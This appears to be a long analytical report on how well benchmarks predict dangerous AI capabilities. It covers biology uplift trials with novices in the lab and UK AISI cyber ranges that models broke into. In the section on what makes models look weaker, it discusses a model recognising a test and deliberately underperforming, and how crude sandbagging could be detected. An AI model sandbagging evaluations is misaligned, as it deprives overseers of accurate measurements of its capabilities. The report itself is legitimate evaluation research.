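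Attackers can also retry a failed step. If they notice each failure when it happens and can retry once, the chance of passing a step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Retrying doesn't help with a mistake that stays hidden until the end.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how many they complete from start to finish. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%. If every project had ten independent steps, these two models would have success rates of 76% and 83% per step. A difference of seven percentage points per step, which could be mistaken for noise on a benchmark, would then lead one model to complete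 two and a half times as many projects as the other.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of formula for tasks that draw on several abilities. In a *compensatory* model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In a *non-compensatory* model, the test-taker needs each of them. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and the familiar S-shaped function σ, simple versions are:

compensatory: chance of success = σ(θ₁ + θ₂)

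non-compensatory: chance of success = σ(θ₁) × σ(θ₂)

Suppose one model scores 3 on knowledge of virology and −1 on coaching beginners, while another scores 1 on both. The compensatory formula gives both models an 88% chance of success. The non-compensatory formula gives the first 26% and the second 53%. If the task needs both abilities, the compensatory formula overestimates both models' chances, and the error is much larger for uneven models like the first, which know far more than they can apply.

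The four-axis index is compensatory, meaning that strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. Its builders at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a non-compensatory version, but it did not settle on a stable answer. That failure isn't evidence that dangerous tasks are compensatory, because the data were sparse and each score was an average over a whole benchmark. If half of a benchmark's questions require knowledge and the other half require planning, a model's strength in one can offset its weakness in the other in the average score, even though it can't on any single question. Researchers would need results on individual questions or steps to tell compensatory tasks from non-compensatory ones.

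### Small gains near a threshold

On an S-shaped curve with a slope of 0.3 per index point, a model five points below the midpoint succeeds 18% of the time, and one five points above it succeeds 82% of the time. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would gain those ten points in less than nine months.

Real scores can rise about this steeply. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an index of 142.0 and scored 19%. Those two results alone imply a slope of about 0.3.

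Extrapolating in a straight line from the bottom of the curve will underestimate the next model's success rate. On the same curve, success rises from 1% at 15 points below the midpoint to 18% at five points below. Adding another 17 percentage points gives a forecast of 35% for a model five points above the midpoint, but the true figure is 82%.

Near the middle of the curve, even the uncertainty in a model's index can change its predicted success rate substantially. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138. For a task with a difficulty of 137 and a slope of 0.3, that interval corresponds to predicted success rates from 23% to 58%.

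A model may also become useful to an attacker before it reaches the midpoint. A model with an 18% chance of success on each attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If the attacker can easily check which attempt worked, an evaluator who waits for the model to succeed reliably will act too late.

### What makes a model look weaker than it is

Weak elicitation is the most familiar cause of underestimates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that in March 2025, the best models' time horizon for operating a computer was about 50 times shorter than in other fields. The developers of OSWorld, one of the tests used, had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. If a model completes 20% of such tasks and clicks cause three quarters of its failures, a tool that fixed the clicking could raise its success rate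 to as much as 80%, although other mistakes would probably then appear.

METR acknowledges that poor tools may not fully explain the models' weakness at computer use, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying code instead of a screenshot. Still, the computer-use horizon was doubling about as fast as the horizons in other fields and was only about two years behind the leading group, so an evaluator who treated the weakness as lasting would soon have been wrong.

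Refusals affect some tests much more than others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions. Answering every refused chemistry question correctly would raise the model's score by only 1.7 points, less than the test's 4.3-point margin of error. But Wallace and colleagues found that refusals reduced the original gpt-oss model's score to zero on OpenAI's long questions about biological threats.

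Safeguards outside a model can also lower its measured score. In Anthropic's own apps, safety filters sent some prompts meant for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company's programming tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators who did not check it could have attributed the weaker model's answers to Fable 5.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. SecureBio considers this an unsolved and increasingly relevant problem, but does not estimate how much it lowers scores. Very crude underperformance would be easy to detect. Guessing on 868 four-option questions should produce about 217 correct answers, so fewer than 190 would suggest that the model was avoiding answers it knew. A model that aimed for a plausible score would pass this check. A low score on hazardous topics alongside high scores in related subjects is another warning sign,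 but filtering hazardous material from the training data would produce the same pattern.

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may have a low general index despite being very capable in their own field. Even modest specialisation matters near a threshold. Claude Fable 5.1's software index is three points above its general index, and on a curve with a slope of 0.3, three points raise the success rate from 50% to 71%.

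Some underestimates come from the test itself. FrontierMath's first version had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so Epoch AI now rescales those scores. Without that correction, a model that solved every problem in those tiers correctly would have scored only about 57%. Epoch also takes each model's highest score across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, to better estimate its best possible performance.

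### What makes a model look stronger than it is

If a test's answers have leaked into the training data, a model can repeat them without having the skill. Suppose a model would really get a fraction p of the questions right and has memorised a fraction L of the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions:

score = p + L × (1 − p)

If 20% of the answers have leaked, a model with a true score of 40% gets 52%, and one with a true score of 80% gets 84%. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak models most, by 12 points in this example compared with 4 for the stronger model. If every model was trained on the same leaked answers, the ranking stays the same, so an unchanged ranking is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

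*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from six benchmarks. The models' rankings mostly stayed the same, but the results suggested that scores on the original wording may overstate the models' abilities. More models tended to do better on the original wording when the benchmark was older, which we would expect if older questions had had more time to leak into training data. However, with only six benchmarks, that trend could easily be due to chance, and the new wording may have been harder for some models.

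The answer options in a multiple-choice test can reveal the right answer even if the test hasn't leaked. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options for WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without the questions themselves. All three models chose the right option for 405 questions, or 32%. Random guessing would have made all three right on about 20 questions if they guessed independently, and on only about 318 even if they always made the same guess.

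If a model with no knowledge of biology used all 405 clues and guessed on the remaining 868 questions, it would get a quarter of those right and score about 49% overall. The usual correction for guessing, which rescales scores so that 25% becomes zero, would still give it 32%.

The true overestimate is probably smaller, because some of those answers required knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example question with the options foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model shown only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can as the only recyclable item, which is close to answering the question properly. BenchMarker therefore has models guess the missing question too, and counts a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

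Written tests also leave out physical skills. METR estimated that models' time horizon on competition mathematics was doubling about every three months, while the time horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. Over 20 months, the first would grow about a hundredfold and the second would only double. The comparison shows how far off forecasters could be if they assumed that physical skills improve as fast as written ones. But driving is very different from coaching a beginner through laboratory work, where the beginner does the physical part, and laboratory trials measure the gap between written and physical skills more directly.

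These errors can cancel out. A model that gains ten points from shortcuts and loses ten to poor prompts will have an accurate score by accident, and fixing only one of the problems would make the estimate worse. An evaluator therefore needs to check for each problem separately.

| Condition | Likely error | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model is stronger than those used to estimate the correlation | Either direction | Its proxy score is outside the range of the older models' scores |
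| The task needs several skills and the model is uneven | Overestimate | One essential skill has a much lower score than the others |
| The evaluator treats failures at different steps as independent | Usually an underestimate | The same attempts fail at several steps, or users can notice and repeat failed steps |
| The evaluator extrapolates in a straight line from near-zero scores | Underestimate | The newest model has its first few successes |
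| Weak elicitation | Underestimate | Most failures have one trivial cause, or better tools raise the score sharply |
| Refusals or outside safeguards | Underestimate | Logs show refusals or answers from another model |
| Deliberate underperformance | Underestimate | The model scores below chance, or far below its scores in neighbouring subjects |
| Specialised training | Underestimate | Scores in the field are above what the general index predicts |
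| Faulty answer key | Underestimate | Several strong models agree on an answer marked wrong |
| Leaked answers | Overestimate | The score falls on reworded or unpublished questions |
| Multiple-choice shortcuts | Overestimate | The model chooses correctly without seeing the question |
| Missing physical skills | Overestimate | All the evidence comes from written or computer-based tests |

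## Biology: from answering questions to laboratory work

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored nearly all the expert virologists who took a troubleshooting exam. Around the same time, researchers gave two groups of beginners access to o3 and other models of its generation. One group answered written biology questions, and the other worked in a laboratory. Together, these results let us see where the models' advantage shrank as the tests moved from a proxy task towards the target capability.

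### The Virology Capabilities Test

The exam was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, many of them with images. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains the choice of subject by noting that experiments often give ambiguous results, which researchers interpret by eye using knowledge that resides "not in textbooks but in lab meetings and hallway conversations". The test leaves out openly hazardous material. It also leaves out general molecular biology, which turned out to matter in the laboratory.

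Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one. Someone guessing at random would get a question with five statements right once in 32 tries. The forum post *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that, under this scoring, experts averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and o3 scored 43.8%.

The marking may exaggerate that gap. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent of the others, an expert who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions completely right. A model that judged 85% correctly would get 44%, twice the expert's score.

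The experts also worked under conditions that suit a model. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. In a laboratory, an expert can look at the sample again, ask a colleague or run another experiment.

Scores kept rising in 2026. In April, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the exam. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to do so. Once a model outscores every expert, its rank among them cannot rise, so that ranking no longer shows whether newer models are improving.

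### A biology index

SecureBio also combines its results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine developers, on over a dozen measures. It shows that the best models score above the expert baselines and are still improving.

If this index closely followed general capability, an evaluator could estimate a new model's biology level without running any biology tests, but SecureBio's announcement gives no figure for the relationship. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026; an RCT is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the help under study) that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields. That agrees with the close link between general capability and WMDP, the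 multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

The link is not exact, though. GPT-6.2 Astra had one of the two highest general indices when Epoch AI tested it in November 2026, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biology. Biology tests can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 set a record on the virology exam, but it scored 53.2% on 96 questions about very rare expert knowledge, while the older GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% on the questions it did not refuse.

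To measure the relationship properly, researchers would need to compare models released at about the same time, because a spread of release dates can raise a correlation by itself.

Many tasks in these tests also no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, according to estimates in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026). Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. An average over all biology questions could therefore rise slowly while models improved quickly at these tasks.

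### Beginners with written questions

Uplift depends on how much a model helps a beginner, and the model's own score shows only what it can answer. Zhang and colleagues compared beginners who could use several models with beginners who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that included the virology exam. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

The researchers recruited two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computer tasks. Most did only one task, under one condition.

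Beginners who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who didn't (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which expert scores were available, the beginners with models also outscored the experts, who had used only the internet. This is strong evidence that people who know little biology can benefit from the models' ability to answer exam questions, at least when their own task is a written exam.

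The size of the gain is less certain than the interval suggests. The results on written questions come from ten people, so each person's habits have a large effect, and some participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts. A ratio can also be large when both rates are low. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying accuracies at about 5% and 17%. If those figures are right, beginners with models still got most answers wrong.

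On one of the longer tasks, by contrast, the design probably reduced the measured gain. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper describing the system behind the task, so people without models already had the most useful document.

The models working alone often did better than beginners using them. Vaccaro and colleagues would interpret this as people failing to use much of what a model can do. A participant could have pasted in the question and copied the answer, so those who did worse than the model must have asked it something different, chosen a weaker model or replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

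Safeguards were not the main obstacle. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty in getting information that could also serve a harmful purpose.

In this trial, an expert had already written the question, chosen the relevant details and listed the possible answers, so even the worst prompt-writers had help that a beginner in a laboratory lacks. If the beginner's cells are dying, they have to notice the problem and decide what to ask.

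### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were brief or had ten or fewer participants. In one pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, employees who had never worked in a biology lab tried to get bacteria to produce a small protein, using either a reasoning model or only the internet for help. Pilots like this help researchers learn how to run a trial, but they are too small to measure uplift with any precision.

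Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience and worked for 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

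The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At the start, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. The developers' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each participant was in.

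| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The model group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. It did better on cell culture and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in cell culture success was not quite significant across all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). Since the researchers made several comparisons, one result at that level is only moderate evidence.

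For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the stage. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. These results suggest that models helped people start and get further, but they are not 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late stage has also passed the earlier ones.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so one or two lucky participants could change the result, as Active Site points out. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

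The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, which is hard to believe, or raising it about two and a half times, which would be important. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%.

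A fivefold gain would have raised the model group's completion rate to 33%, or about 25 people, but only four finished. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models, used in this way over eight weeks, did not greatly increase beginners' chances of completing the whole sequence, though it is almost no evidence against a smaller gain.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so data from a task with many successes can inform the estimate for a task with few. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any gain at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the estimate is more a reason to run another trial than a settled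 result.

Small gains on each task could compound into a large one. If models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, people would complete all three 2.9 times as often, which is just outside the interval for the whole sequence. If the ratio for each task were 1.2, the combined ratio would be 1.7, well inside the interval. An evaluator who assumed a ratio of 1.42 for every task and multiplied them would probably overstate these models' effect.

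The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, Hong and colleagues simplified the cloning task, and no one had to use the product of one task in the next. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study at home, get help from anyone else or continue after eight weeks.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. o3's exam score had already been public for months, so the forecasts are a rough measure of informed people's ability to predict laboratory performance from written tests. The table gives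 each group's median prediction for the core sequence and the rates Active Site assumed when it planned the trial.

| Source | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Nearly everyone expected the models to help much more than they did. Luck can't explain the forecasters' error, because if the true success rate with models had been 27%, about 21 people would have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been negligible.

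The virologists had the largest errors, but they expected the smallest proportional gain. Their ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled analysis's 1.32 for the core sequence, though this may be a coincidence, since there were only 17 virologists and the estimate is very uncertain. They misjudged how hard the work is for an unaided beginner. A forecast can therefore fail by misjudging the task's difficulty as well as the model's ability, and benchmark data on models can't correct an error about the task's difficulty.

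The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly after they learned the result, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When the researchers asked them to imagine a later trial in which models raised success from 5% to 25%, the median estimate was 0.7%. Forecasters evidently treat the laboratory tasks as a useful but loose proxy for a real attack, since a fivefold gain in the laboratory only about doubled their estimate of the risk.

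### Tacit knowledge and poor questions

One possible reason that models that beat virologists at answering written questions helped beginners so little is that laboratory skill depends on tacit knowledge. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn it from hands-on mentors, and that delicate procedures rely on muscle memory and on knowing how things should look and feel. A model can describe a movement without being able to show someone that they are doing it wrong.

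Some of the trial's results fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

Cell culture is harder to explain in this way. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because it depends on keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded without a mentor. A motivated beginner with videos, materials and several weeks to practise can evidently learn some of what experts call tacit knowledge.

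Another explanation is that beginners don't know what to ask. They may not notice that an answer is missing something, whereas an expert can recognise a doubtful answer and follow it up. Although a photograph is often the easiest way to describe a failed experiment, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues' online results also suggest this explanation, since their beginners often did worse than the models they were using.

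Neither the amount of text that people exchanged with models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. This is some evidence that using the models badly was not the whole problem, since we might otherwise expect people who used them more to do better. But someone who is struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit, and the amount of use is a poor measure of how well people used the models.

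Among people with only the internet, those who scored higher on a short puzzle test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95). The odds ratio was similar in the model group (1.84), but that association could have been due to chance. Such a test is thus a usable proxy for how a person will cope with unfamiliar laboratory work. The models' scores on a much more relevant exam did not predict how much the models would help.

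### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Both explanations assume that the models gave good advice, or would have if asked properly. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND checked this assumption in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026). They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, reconstructed what each person did and when, and compared this with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

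The researchers began with a part of the cloning task that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A wrong choice would make them fail, however well they did the lab work. The researchers expected models to be especially useful here because the DNA sequences contained all the necessary information. The notebooks also made the results easy to check.

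Of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials, 56 were counted in the original analysis as having asked for the right ones, but many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA at once. The count suggested that this step went well, and since only 12 people went on to complete the task, manual work looked like the main obstacle. Because a request could include wrong pieces as well as the right ones, Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what each person had used in their last attempt.

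| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

By this count, 31 of the 60 people had a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but did not complete the laboratory part. The other 12 succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 people with a workable plan, compared with 21% under the original count.

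Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the manual step could be "as high as" 41%, because some of those who planned badly might have failed at the bench too. People who worked out the right plan were probably also more careful or more able than the rest. Of the 29 people with a good plan, 17 still failed, and a lack of tacit knowledge could explain many of those failures.

The transcripts show that models frequently gave incorrect advice. The notebooks alone could not establish this, since a participant might have written down a wrong plan after misreading a correct answer. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

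We can roughly estimate how many completions were lost at this step. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. Four of those 12 also finished the whole core sequence. At the same rate, about eight of the 25 would have finished it, for a completion rate of 11%, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. This estimate is generous, because it assumes the people who planned badly were as capable as those who planned well. Even so, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference that large.

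The result changes what the trial implies about proxy tasks, because part of the gap between the exam and the laboratory was a gap between two written skills. The virology exam does not cover general molecular biology, so o3's score on it was not evidence that o3 could plan a cloning experiment. Active Site did consider cloning benchmarks when it chose the models, but the best available model may still not be good enough. People learn virology and cloning in the same training, so a virologist with o3's exam score would almost certainly have been able to do the cloning step. An evaluator could not assume the same of a model and had to check whether it could plan the cloning.

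It also means that a test without human participants could have predicted part of the disappointing result. An evaluator who listed the steps and tested models on each would have found that they were unreliable at one essential step.

### How much more newer models might help

Better models would do little about beginners' lack of tacit knowledge, but they can reduce another barrier, wrong advice. Developers can fix wrong advice and seem to have fixed much of it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several serious errors that the trial's models had made. Newer models also cope much better with low-quality prompts. They could therefore give beginners better advice and depend less on how well beginners ask for it.

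That makes the forecasters' revised predictions look too cautious. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected a 7% success rate with models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. By the rough estimate above, correct advice on a single step might have raised the rate to 11% in 2025. The forecasters had overestimated how far exam scores would carry over to laboratory work. They may then have overcorrected by attributing the result to the limits of beginners, when it was partly due to the limits of that year's models.

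This is still a prediction, because better answers on a computer don't show that a beginner would follow them correctly. If a model fixes the planning, beginners may just fail at the lab work instead. The success rate at the manual step was 41%, so even with better planning, most people in the trial would have failed at least one task.

Benchmark designers are trying to use material closer to what a beginner would show a model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI notes that older benchmarks use charts and images that researchers selected for publication, so they may miss the ambiguity of ordinary work. The participants' own questions would also make a good test, because they are incomplete requests of a kind that expert-written exams lack. Scores on them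 might be among the correlates of uplift that SecureBio wants to find.

Only another trial could show whether such scores predict success. METR's essay proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was under way, so no trial could keep up with every release. The trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimates for the virology exam ($0.4 million) and for another set of biology benchmarks ($2.9 million). Staff time was scarcer than money, since four staff spent more than a year on the trial.

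### Beginners or trained people

All this evidence concerns people with almost no laboratory experience. The forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that trained people may be the group that matters. A biologist who wants to cause harm already has the manual skills that most beginners lacked, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and may need help with only one or two difficult steps.

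The objection has some force because the same proportional gain adds more successes among people who are already likely to succeed. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, it adds an average of two successes among 100 beginners with a 5% chance, and 20 among 100 trained people with a 50% chance. But there are far more beginners than trained biologists, and an expert might gain much less from a model that mostly repeats what they know. Neither the Active Site trial nor the virology exam shows how much experts would gain. The exam compares models with experts, not experts with and without models.

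Safeguards may also work less well against experienced people than against beginners. When SecureBio questioned GPT-5.5, the model tended to withhold practical details but discuss concepts. SecureBio thinks this limits how much the model helps beginners, but that experienced people could still use it to find the bottlenecks in a project and choose a research direction.

Trials with trained people are harder to run. Beginners are fairly interchangeable, but one expert may have three years of experience with cell culture and another twenty years with viruses. Success is also difficult to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure. A reader of the forum post suggests recruiting about 100 experts and relying on random assignment to balance the groups. That would make the comparison fair, but with 50 people in each group, the usual test would have only about a 55%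 chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%. An 80% chance would require about 180 people in total, more than Active Site recruited from a much larger pool.

Researchers could use fewer experts if each did some tasks with a model and similar tasks without one, as the ten people in Zhang and colleagues' trial did. Differences in experience would matter less because each expert's results with the model would be compared with their own results without it. Experts might apply what they learned from the model to the tasks without it, so the tasks would have to be different enough to prevent this but similar enough to compare.

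## Computer security: from coding and mathematics to attacks

Evaluators can test something closer to the target capability in computer security than in biology. A government can build a network for an imaginary company and see whether a model breaks into it. Evaluators can then check how well easier tests predicted the result.

### From questions to whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' security skills since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat, which mainly tests their knowledge. It then added capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which a model must find and use a weakness in a small target to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its hardest tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks in which a model must get many steps right in a row.

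*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved beyond puzzles because they are too simple and unrealistic, and mostly leave out the monitoring that real defenders use.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and a model gets credit for each one it reaches, so evaluators can compare models even when none of them finishes.

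Security knowledge alone is not enough for a model to do well in these tests. The version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained in security failed mostly because of general faults, such as giving up too soon, which a knowledge test does not measure.

### How well puzzles predicted attacks on networks

GPT-5 finished 25th in one of 2025's hardest capture-the-flag competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. A person with that result would probably be able to break into a small, weakly defended network within a few days. But no model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI had already tried GPT-5.1 Codex, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5, without success. As with the virology exam, a high rank among human experts overstated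 what models could do in a longer task.

Scores on the hardest puzzles did help to identify the models that could complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, whereas GPT-5.4 had failed all ten attempts.

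Easier puzzles were much less informative. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the apprentice-level puzzles, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. An evaluator with only the apprentice-level results would have judged Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 about equally dangerous.

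Puzzles also overestimated the abilities of two Chinese open-weight models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 puzzles and The Last Ones.

| Model | Similar model on puzzles | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled at about the level of the older Opus 4.5 |
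| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5 |

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than puzzles. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular security skill or because it cannot carry out a long plan. The difference matters to an evaluator because better tools might fix the second problem.

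A failure can also have nothing to do with the skill that a test is supposed to measure. AISI built another range, Cooling Tower, to test attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial equipment. Within weeks, a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so it would have been a mistake to rule out such attacks based on the first result.

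By then the puzzles were too easy for the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles in every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Under the same limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. Two models with nearly perfect scores could still differ greatly on a harder test.

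### The hardest network

That happened in December 2026, when AISI published the results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger protections than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI told the models only to take control of the part of the network that the fictional company uses for research.

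GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, failed every time. Luck is a poor explanation for the difference, since even with a true success rate of 78%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

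Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI also made a set-up mistake that gave the models better initial access than intended, so they could skip the planned first stage.

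The results therefore don't show that the Astra models could break into a well-defended real company. They are stronger evidence that the Astra models are more capable than Sol, which presumably had the same advantages and still failed. AISI also notes that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, so the test could underestimate what a determined attacker could do with one of these models.

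Irregular, a second group of testers, found a limit that the Zero Energy results do not show. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to successfully attacking fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" can describe networks with very different defences. So an evaluator judging whether a model can attack a power company needs to know which defences were running.

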